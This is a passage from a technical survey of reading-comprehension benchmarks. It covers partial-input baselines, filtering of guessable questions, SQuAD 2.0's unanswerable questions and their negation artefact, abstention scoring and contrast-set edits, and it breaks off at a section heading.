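Suppose a system answers 100 questions with four options each, and gets 55 right without the passages and 85 right with them. The passages have added 30 correct answers out of a possible 45, but some of the original 55 were probably lucky guesses. If the system could work out 40 answers without the passages and guessed at random on the other 60, it would get about 15 of those right. About 60 questions would then depend on the passage. If the system still gets the other 40 right when it has the passages, it answers 45 of these 60 correctly, or 75%, which is a better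 estimate of its reading than the overall score of 85%.

A dataset's makers should report the score on complete items, the score with each part hidden and the scores of simple programs. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests how models find information in document collections, estimates that random guessing on yes/no and two-way questions would get about 3% of all its questions right. It counts memorised facts separately.

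### Five datasets in 2018

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, pointed out that many papers introducing datasets did not report these baselines. They ran the baselines on five popular datasets, using neural networks designed for reading comprehension. To hide the question, they replaced it with a random one. To hide the passage, they replaced it with a random passage or, where the system had to pick its answer from the text, with random words and the possible answers scattered among them.

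The worst results were on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. Models without the question scored above 50% on 14 tasks and got everything right on one. On another task, a model without the passage scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model. Some comparisons are less informative because the full model did poorly. On task 3, it scored 39%, while the model without the question scored 60%. Seeing the question is unlikely to have made the task harder, so the full model had probably failed to learn it.

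The table shows results for the other four datasets. In the first three, the system fills in a missing word or name. The scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, where they are F1.

| Dataset | Complete item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
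| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Each item in the Children's Book Test has 20 sentences from a story, followed by a sentence with a missing word and ten candidates for that word. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, one of the networks tested did slightly better without the story than with it. This is not surprising, since a reader can usually guess the preposition in a sentence like "She sat ___ the chair" without the story.

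Kaushik and Lipton also found that a model did about as well on names with only the last of the 20 sentences (22.8%) as with the whole story (22.6%), although on common nouns it dropped from 31.6% to 24.8%. But this model was weak. The network in the table scored 74.9% on names, so it may well have used parts of the story that the weaker model could not.

Scores depended more on the question in CNN than in Who-did-What. CNN replaces names with anonymous labels so that a system cannot use what it knows about the people. Who-did-What keeps the real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models had memorised facts about the people named. Part of the difference, however, arises because guessing succeeds more often on Who-did-What, which offers 3.5 candidates per question on average, while a CNN passage contains about 26 names. Counting only points above chance, the model without the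 question keeps roughly 60% of its performance on Who-did-What and a little under half on CNN.

SQuAD had the lowest partial-input scores, and Kaushik and Lipton said it was designed with unusual care. Without the question, their model scored 14.8 on it, far below the 49.5 that Sen and Saffari's model reached on SQuAD 2.0. Models earn nothing for abstaining on the original SQuAD, so the gap supports the view that Sen and Saffari's model earned most of its points by abstaining.

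### Multiple choice without the passage

Answer options give a system much more information than a blank does. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) trained one system on complete items from RACE++, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese students, and another on the same items without the passages. They tested both on five datasets. The last column below uses Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's formula, which counts only points above chance.

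| Dataset | With passage | Without passage | Chance | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ (English exams) | 86.8 | 59.1 | 25.0 | 55% |
| COSMOSQA (everyday reasoning) | 73.2 | 52.8 | 25.0 | 58% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 48.8 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 55% |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 86.0 | 46.1 | 33.3 | 24% |
| IBM-Debater (speeches) | 65.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% |

The task in IBM-Debater is to decide whether a speech argues for or against a position. Every topic has equal numbers of speeches on each side, so the topic gives no clue to the answer. This simple design worked, although the dataset is small (200 speeches) and even the full system did not perform very well.

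Raina and colleagues also gave the full system a growing share of each passage. On written texts, accuracy rose roughly in line with the share, which suggests that the useful information was spread throughout. On the speeches, the first 20% gave 64.5% accuracy, almost the same as the score with the whole speech, while the last 20% gave 52.5%. A test that requires the passage can therefore depend on only a small part of it.

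Current models can guess many of these answers without special training. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested eleven models on 380 questions from RACE, an earlier version of the same exam collection. The models scored 47–67% without the passages and 87–96% with them. RACE has been public since 2017, so the models may have memorised some of the answers.

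### Options alone

Systems can often do without the question as well. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the options alone, it scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag that was meant to remove this kind of problem.

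Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from three knowledge tests. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The researchers then read the reasoning some models wrote before answering.

Some of the cues that let a model answer without seeing the question are shallow. One question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle.

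More often, the models used relevant knowledge. They recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out what the question was. When they tried to work out the question, their version matched the real one in 83% of correct answers on ARC and 9% of wrong ones. The written reasoning passed several checks, but it may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, makes the same distinction and treats success as less worrying if the model inferred the question.

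Balepur and colleagues conclude that a system's success without seeing the question is not always a flaw. This is reasonable for a science test, where working out the question takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. It is a weaker defence of a reading test, because a system can work out the question and answer it from general knowledge without reading the passage.

### Students without the passage

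Psychologists had a similar dispute about reading tests for people. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Without the passages, the students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Katz and colleagues concluded that the questions largely measured something other than reading comprehension. But a good vocabulary and sound reasoning would help people both to read passages and to guess without them, so the correlation with verbal SAT scores is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

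*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) examined how students answered questions for a revised SAT without seeing the passages. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 high-school students did better than chance but worse than students who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The most common and most successful strategies were to choose answers that fitted the other questions and to work out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set.

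Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, used such results to defend the SAT. They found that students guessed better when they had more questions about the same missing passage and argued that looking for a coherent theme is also part of normal reading. The Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, published their paper. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, found that students could still score well above chance on the revised test and judged more than 60% of its questions to be flawed.

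The two sides disagree more about what counts as reading comprehension than about the results. The students were showing some comprehension if it means using language and reasoning to find a coherent meaning, but not under the narrower definition in this report's first section, which requires an answer to depend on what the passage says. In partial-input tests, a system that sees all the questions about a passage together has more clues than one that sees them one at a time, so researchers should report how they presented the questions.

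### What low and high scores leave open

SQuAD could still contain artefacts despite its low partial-input scores. A system that looks for the passage words nearest to the question's words needs both texts, so hiding either one disables this shortcut along with any real comprehension. Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic works this way, and it could account for most of their system's correct answers.

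Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI, another dataset for natural language inference, by adding a code word to each of the two sentences in an item. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "follows", while A and F meant "contradicts". Each code word appeared equally often with all three answers, so a model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model that saw both could get every item right from the code words alone.

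SNLI also provides a natural example. A model that saw only the second sentence of each item scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradicts". The most similar training examples included several about children smiling at cameras.

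As with Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's models, a system that scores highly on partial input may still use the passage when it has one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that diagnose the errors of AI agents, distinguishes between being able to answer from partial input and relying on it. It tests for reliance by moving a misleading cue while leaving the actual error in place. If the answer changes, the cue must be responsible. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an earlier proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to use altered items for the same purpose.

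The museum passage from the first section allows a similar check. Most language models can answer without any passage that Neil Armstrong reached the Moon in 1969. If the passage gives the year as 1972 and a model answers "1972", it has used the passage, even though it could have answered the original question from memory. A partial-input test alone would count this question as a failure of the dataset, without showing how the model answers it when the passage is present.

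### Deleting the questions that systems can guess

Dataset designers can remove every question that a model answers correctly without the passage. In the invented example above, this would delete 55 of the 100 questions, including about 15 that the system got right by luck. Requiring several correct answers before removing a question reduces the number lost to lucky guesses. Eltahir and colleagues removed questions from QuALITY, the dataset of long articles, if at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. This rule removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, but would have removed 15.6% if the models had guessed at random. It would have removed 64.4% of RACE, so they kept all the questions in that dataset.

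The questions that remain after filtering may still be easy for another model to guess. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from each legal question, in eight random orders, and deleted the question if the model was right at least five times. This kept 67.8% of the questions. Without seeing the question, Haiku then scored 20.4% on this set, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Most of the other models scored much lower than GPT-5.6. On Eltahir and colleagues' filtered questions, a model that had not helped to choose them scored only 33%, but that model was small (Qwen3-8B), and a stronger one might have guessed more.

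Haiku's score of 20.4% also points to a new artefact. It is below the 25% expected by chance, so the option that looks most plausible to Haiku is now wrong too often. A system could exploit this by avoiding plausible options. Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem either, because it lowered the score without the question to 16.8%.

Deleting questions also changes what a test covers. Ovcharov's filter kept 74.3% of the questions on administrative law but only 61.4% of those on general legal knowledge. In reading comprehension, such a filter would tend to remove questions about familiar things, which people often ask. A museum visitor might well want to know where Armstrong's spacecraft went, although many people could answer that without the passage. A dataset without such questions would give too much weight to obscure or surprising facts.

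For dataset makers who want to represent the questions people ask, it seems better to keep the guessable ones and report their scores separately. Those who want to isolate reading can delete some of the guessable questions, but they should check the remaining questions with models that were not used to select them. They can also make the wrong options more like the right one, or drop the options, as Chandak and colleagues recommend. Without passages or options, the four OLMo-family models tested by Wu and colleagues answered only 3–9% of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), where models complete open-ended tasks based on real-life material, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 19.3% to 1.7% without that material.

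## SQuAD 2.0 and the use of unanswerable questions

Partial-input tests hide the passage to see whether a system needs it. Dataset makers can also keep the passage and ask a question it does not answer. A system that reads the passage should abstain, while one that only looks for the best match will answer anyway. SQuAD 2.0 made such questions a standard part of reading-comprehension tests in 2018. They were hard for the systems of the time, but the way people wrote them introduced a new artefact.

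### Why a guaranteed answer makes guessing safe

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a system can pick the most likely span without checking whether the passage supports that answer.

Suppose someone asks, "Who designed the spacecraft that took Neil Armstrong to the Moon?" The museum passage from the first section doesn't contain the answer. But Tom Okafor is the only person in it who designed anything, so a system that must return a span will probably choose him. The system picks the span that best matches the question, even if the match is poor. The original SQuAD doesn't penalise this, because every question in it has an answer in its passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who made SQuAD 2.0, considered guaranteed answers a root cause of the shortcuts that earlier studies had found.

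### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. Crowdworkers wrote up to five for each paragraph, using the paragraph's original questions as examples. They had about seven minutes per paragraph and earned $10.50 an hour. The team discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because many of these people had misunderstood the task and given up.

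Each question had to meet two requirements:

- **Relevance.** It had to be about the paragraph's topic and mention things in the paragraph. Otherwise a system could recognise unanswerable questions by their low question-passage overlap.
- **A plausible wrong answer.** The paragraph had to contain something of the type the question asks for. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph mentions none, a system can abstain without reading any further.

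The question about the spacecraft meets both. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them into seven categories. The examples below are invented and refer to the museum passage.

| Category | Share | Example | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Which city did Tom Okafor never visit? | Turin |
| Antonym | 20% | Who closed the museum? | Ada Brandt |
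| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | What did Tom Okafor design after a visit to Milan? | The main hall |
| Conflict with the passage | 15% | Whose original spacecraft is in the hall? | Neil Armstrong |
| Condition that nothing meets | 4% | Which founder of the museum went to the Moon? | Neil Armstrong |
| Passage simply doesn't say | 24% | Who paid for the main hall? | Ada Brandt |
| Answerable after all | 7% | Who set up the museum? | None: "Ada Brandt" is correct |

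The last row is an error rate, and with a sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. If it is 7%, about 3.5% of all development questions have the wrong label, and a perfect reader would lose points on them.

Unanswerable questions make up 33.4% of the training set, 50.1% of the development set and 48.9% of the test set. The training share is lower because the team removed articles with no unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but kept them in the training set.

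### Results in 2018

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three systems on SQuAD 2.0 and compared their test F1 scores with published F1 scores for similar systems on SQuAD 1.1. Each of the three estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained if that probability exceeded a threshold.

| System | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
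| DocumentQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 48.9 |

The best system's score fell from 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 to 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while people did almost as well on both. The human scores are not quite comparable, because the SQuAD 2.0 score comes from a majority vote among several people and the SQuAD 1.1 score from one person's answers. But this difference can't account for much of the 23-point gap between people and the best system on SQuAD 2.0. The system closed only 43% of the gap between the score for always abstaining and the human score.

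The plausible wrong answers worked as intended. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time they gave exactly the answer the question writer had marked as plausible.

The team also tested whether programs could produce equally hard questions at almost no cost. One method paired each question with another paragraph from the same article that shared words with the question. The other edited existing questions by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and replacing words with their antonyms. The team trained and tested the three systems on each kind, keeping the answerable test questions the same. The best development scores were 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the edited questions, compared with 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0.

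The mismatched paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, so they failed the first requirement. The result for edited questions is more surprising, because 41% of the human-written sample also relied on antonyms or swaps. The program's edits were probably easier to detect because they followed a few fixed rules and because the systems had seen thousands of them in training. A system that had never seen such edits might have found them much harder to detect.

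SQuAD 2.0 did not stay difficult for long. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports that several models had passed the human score by January 2021. One of them, Retro-Reader, could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy.

### How the share of unanswerable questions affects the score

A SQuAD 2.0 score combines two abilities. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, a the average F1 on answerable questions, and b the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Abstaining on an answerable question counts as zero in a. The overall score is then

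S = (1 − u)a + ub

A system that always abstains scores 0% on answerable questions and 100% on unanswerable ones, so its total score equals the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. A system that never abstains earns points only on answerable questions, so its total is its score on those questions multiplied by their proportion of the test set. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, a total of about 66 could come from scores of 80 on answerable questions and 52 on unanswerable ones, or from 60 and 73.

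The choice of u can also decide which system looks better. Suppose a cautious system has a = 60 and b = 90, and a bold one has a = 85 and b = 40:

| Unanswerable share (u) | Cautious system | Bold system | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0 | 80.5 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 66.0 | 76.0 | 20.0 |
| 33.3% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

Both systems are the same in every row, but the bold one scores 17.5 points higher than the other when a tenth of the questions are unanswerable and 12.5 points lower when half are. MRQA 2019, a shared task on cross-dataset evaluation, left out unanswerable questions, which avoids this problem.

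Systems can also adapt to u. Suppose a system thinks there is a probability p that a question has no answer, and expects its best span to earn an F1 of f (between 0 and 1) if there is one. Answering earns (1 − p)f on average, and abstaining earns p. It should therefore abstain when

p > f / (1 + f)

If a system's expected F1 on answerable questions is 0.5, it scores higher by abstaining whenever the probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds one third. At a probability of 0.4, it should therefore abstain, even though the passage probably contains an answer. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues set each system's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the development set. This common practice fits the threshold to a set where half of the questions are unanswerable, so it may be far too cautious for users who mostly ask answerable questions.

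SQuAD 2.0's rule gives no credit for admitting uncertainty about a question that does have an answer. Abstaining then earns the same as a wrong answer, so a system that is sure the answer is somewhere in the passage should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation commonly reward guessing in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post on the same subject, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

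| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini would score −51. A talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes such penalties, sized by how confident a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3.

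A reading-comprehension dataset could use a similar penalty and still give full marks for abstaining on unanswerable questions. Reporting a, b and u lets others calculate the score for a different mix of questions, whatever the scoring rule.

### Negation as a sign that a question is unanswerable

Sen and Saffari discovered an artefact in SQuAD 2.0 when they tested whether models understand negation. They negated every test question in their five datasets, either by changing the verb, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", or by inserting "never" before the main verb. They kept the original reference answers, so a high score meant that a model was ignoring the negation and still giving the original answer.

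The table also shows each model's usual F1 on answerable questions, from the experiment with random training labels, and how many of the negative questions in each training set were unanswerable.

| Dataset | F1, answerable questions | F1, negated questions | Training questions with "n't" that are unanswerable | Training questions with "never" that are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
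| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.1 | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 14% | 6% |

Sen and Saffari concluded that the SQuAD model's apparent understanding of negation came from an artefact in its training data. It was the only model that almost never gave the original answer to a negated question. Only a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, but the share rises to 85% for those with "n't" and 89% for those with "never", so a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees one of these words. They also concluded that none of the five datasets prepares a model properly for negation.

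The artefact probably comes from the writing task. A worker who has seven minutes to write five impossible questions, and can see answerable ones, can make an answerable question impossible by adding "never". People who write ordinary questions about a paragraph have little reason to use the word.

Sen and Saffari compared the negation scores with overall F1 scores and said that the other four models gave the original answer 48–94% of the time. The negation scores probably cover only questions that were answerable before the change. If all questions counted, a SQuAD model that always abstained would score 50.1. These four models kept 79–98% of their F1 on answerable questions, so negation affected their answers even less than the published comparison suggests.

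The test also counts any response other than the original answer as success, a problem that a better baseline would not solve. If the original answer is "Ada Brandt", a model scores zero on "Who didn't found the museum?" whether it abstains, answers "Tom Okafor" or answers "Turin". Whether abstaining is right depends on how one reads the question. The annotation rules in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) treat "What isn't X?" as answerable if the paragraph contains anything suitable that isn't X. By this rule, "Tom Okafor" is correct and abstaining is a mistake. Sen and Saffari could have tested their explanation by reporting how often the SQuAD model abstained and writing new reference answers for a sample of negated questions.

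The wording of SQuAD 2.0 questions contains clues beyond negation about whether they are answerable. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, a model that saw only the questions classified 63.0% of them correctly as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation accounted for 9% of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues examined, so a rule based on it could add only about 4.5 points to the accuracy of guessing. Other clues must account for the rest, perhaps odd combinations of names, or words like "unconditionally".

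Even so, SQuAD 2.0 does better on this check than datasets with naturally occurring unanswerable questions. Questions alone gave 72.7% accuracy on Natural Questions and 70.2% on TyDi QA, where always choosing the more common label gives about 58–59%. When only points above the baseline are counted, models without the text kept 58% of their performance on Natural Questions and 57% on TyDi QA, but 29% on SQuAD 2.0. Some Google searches look unanswerable even without the text, because they are too vague or ask for a top-ten list that no single paragraph is likely to contain. In SQuAD 2.0, letting workers imitate existing questions made the answerable and unanswerable questions look more similar.

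To avoid the negation artefact, dataset makers could have workers write answerable questions with "never" and "n't" too. Before they finish collecting questions, they could also look for other words that are much more common in unanswerable questions.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

General language models can abstain in any words they like, and they often have to do so without special training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions between them. They cover six situations in which a model should not give a definite answer:

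- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The text lacks necessary information.
- The question itself is unclear.

SQuAD 2.0 belongs to the fifth group, although many of its questions, such as "Who closed the museum?", also assume something the passage doesn't support.

The main measure is abstention recall (b in the formula above). The table compares the average scores across datasets of two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with those of the models they were built from.

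| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate but reduced how often they abstained by an average of 24 percentage points. If these averages applied to a single dataset, s1.1 would score higher overall than Qwen2.5 only if fewer than about 15% of the questions were unanswerable. A test without unanswerable questions would show only the gain in accuracy. Larger models did not do much better. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

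The scores depend on another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which classified each response as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time but missed 17% of the abstentions. Its prompt also included the label for whether abstaining was appropriate, which could have influenced its classifications. Having models abstain with a fixed phrase avoids the need for such a classifier. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used part of AbstentionBench, the newly trained model abstained with an exact "I don't know" that a simple program could detect.

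Later studies suggest that reasoning models often notice missing information but answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models mathematics problems that had no valid answer, and told them to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. The models abstained on only 17–54% of the problems. The researchers then interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning until it ran out of space, it correctly abstained at one of these points.

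Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. All the reasoning models they tested abstained less reliably than people, even though the models were told that information might be missing. The comparison somewhat favours people, who chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to abstain in free text. The team also trained four models with a reward for correct responses and a penalty for continuing to reason after identifying the missing information. This improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about three percentage points.

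Most of these models are small, and mathematics problems differ from ordinary reading passages, but the results affect how to interpret b on any dataset. A model that answers an unanswerable question may still be able to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Asking it separately whether the passage answers the question would help distinguish poor reading from a tendency to answer anyway.

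### Deleting one piece of evidence

In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions share their passages with answerable ones. Du and Hu (2026) used this in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* to assemble 800 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same paragraph. Because the two questions differ, their wording can still reveal which one is answerable.

Dataset designers can instead keep the question and change the passage. If they delete the sentence about Tom Okafor from the museum passage, "Who designed the main hall?" becomes unanswerable. A dataset with both versions of the passage contains the same question once as answerable and once as unanswerable, so a system that sees only the questions cannot beat chance at predicting which are answerable, even by looking for the word "never".

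Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, applied this idea to 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. The researchers removed one example from each puzzle. To choose it, they gave every example j a score:

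D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

The researchers counted a word as needed for a question if it appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), which is needed for two questions. Deleting that example should make both questions unanswerable. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring example in one version of each puzzle and a random example in another.

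They gave the puzzles to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told them to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles that the model had also failed to answer in their original form, the counts are zero, two and 21. Claude's 21 abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so it was not abstaining mainly where the important evidence was missing.

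These counts are weaker evidence than they look. They are counts of whole puzzles, but a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and a solver might work out a missing word from related forms. Gemini judged 13 of the 46 puzzles affected by targeted deletions to be still solvable. The models may also have seen the published answers in training. In 21 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the score increases may be due to chance.

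Similar problems arise with ordinary passages. *SELD* (2026), a study of what is lost when systems shorten long texts, used MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts. It examined questions that a model answered correctly from the full text and for which it also gave a usable response to the unanswerable version. The model repeated its correct answer for 18.3–22.4% of these questions. The repeated answer may have come from prior knowledge, a guess or an inference from the remaining text. By the definition of comprehension in the first section, the model has failed, because its answer did not change with the passage. But if the remaining text still supports the answer, the dataset is wrong to treat the question as unanswerable.

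Deletion can introduce artefacts in the passage as well. Without the sentence about Tom Okafor, the museum passage goes from the museum's founding to "The hall holds a model", and the sudden mention of a hall shows that something is missing. *SELD* compares each key deletion with the deletion of another sentence of equal length. Dataset makers could likewise delete another sentence of equal length from the answerable versions, so that a gap no longer reveals the label. Cruder changes are easier to spot. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on document images, has one type of item that hides half of the pages with evidence and cuts off the rest at the middle. A model could learn to abstain whenever a page is cut off.

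*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) uses three versions of the text for the same reason, combining each question with the supporting documents alone, with the same documents plus misleading ones, and with the misleading ones alone. The misleading documents appear in both an answerable and an unanswerable version, so a system cannot treat them as a sign that it should abstain. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants remember charts and screenshots from earlier in a conversation, matches 100 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones on the same topics and in the same format. It also records how easily someone could guess each answer from clues such as file names.

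Matched answerable and unanswerable versions allow a stricter score, in which a system earns a point only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. A system that always abstains, or never does, then scores zero.

### Choosing a source of unanswerable questions

| Method | Cost | Realism | Likely artefacts and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write impossible questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | About 25 cents or more per question, plus checking | Low: few real users try to ask impossible questions | Words such as "never"; some questions are answerable |
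| People ask without seeing the text (Natural Questions, TyDi QA, NewsQA) | High: annotators must search whole documents | High | Vague questions; annotators miss answers |
| A program pairs a question with another paragraph | Almost nothing | Fairly high: search engines also return the wrong text | Irrelevant paragraphs; no plausible answer; the new paragraph may contain the answer |
| A program edits the question | Almost nothing | Low | The same few edits again and again |
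| Someone deletes the evidence from the passage | Low if the evidence is already marked | Moderate: real documents can be incomplete | Gaps in the text; other evidence remains; models know the answer |

Questions from people who haven't seen the text come closest to real use, but dataset designers have little control over how many are unanswerable. The share is 9.5% in NewsQA and 59.9% in TyDi QA's training set. Like NewsQA, the later dataset RepLiQA has questions that people wrote from summaries.

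The labels are also less certain. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports that pairs of annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable. One annotator missed the name of the actor who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, although it was on the page. A question that the page doesn't answer may still be easy for a language model. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded a version of Natural Questions from AbstentionBench because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without any text.

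If a dataset is meant to isolate reading, deleting evidence from the passage seems the best way to make questions unanswerable, provided that the answerable versions have similar gaps. People should then try to answer both versions, because a program can confirm that a sentence is gone but not that the rest of the passage no longer implies the answer. If a dataset is meant to predict how well a system will serve its users, it is better to collect their real questions and keep the unanswerable ones in the proportion in which they occur.

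## Contrast sets and other variations of a question

Deleting a sentence from a passage can make a question unanswerable. Other small edits change the correct answer or leave it the same. Researchers can compare a system's answers before and after such edits to see what those answers depend on.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

One question about the museum passage from the first section could be "Which happened first, the Moon landing or the founding of the museum?" The passage dates the landing to 1969 and the founding to 1971, so the answer is the Moon landing.

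| Edit | Edited item | Right answer | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Which came earlier, the Moon landing or the museum's foundation? | The Moon landing | Too sensitive |
| Add a filler word | Which actually happened first, the Moon landing or the founding of the museum? | The Moon landing | Too sensitive |
| Swap the events in the question | Which happened first, the founding of the museum or the Moon landing? | The Moon landing | Too sensitive |
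| Invert the meaning | Which happened last, the Moon landing or the founding of the museum? | The founding | Not sensitive enough |
| Swap the dates in the passage | The original question, with the founding in 1969 and the landing in 1971 | The founding | Not sensitive enough |
| Add a reasoning step | How many years after the Moon landing did Ada Brandt found the museum? | Two | Not sensitive enough |

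If rewording the question changes a system's answer, the system is too sensitive to wording. If swapping the dates doesn't change its answer, the system isn't sensitive enough to the passage, perhaps because it is answering from memory.

A dataset needs both edits that keep the answer and edits that change it, because rewording alone would not catch a system that ignores most of the question. But if every edit reversed the answer, a system that switched its answer whenever anything changed would appear to be using the whole question. Researchers have mostly studied edits that keep the answer, such as Sen and Saffari's filler words. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 kinds of test from 44 papers. Of the 14 for questions about a passage, only two are meant to change the answer.

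### How to build a contrast set

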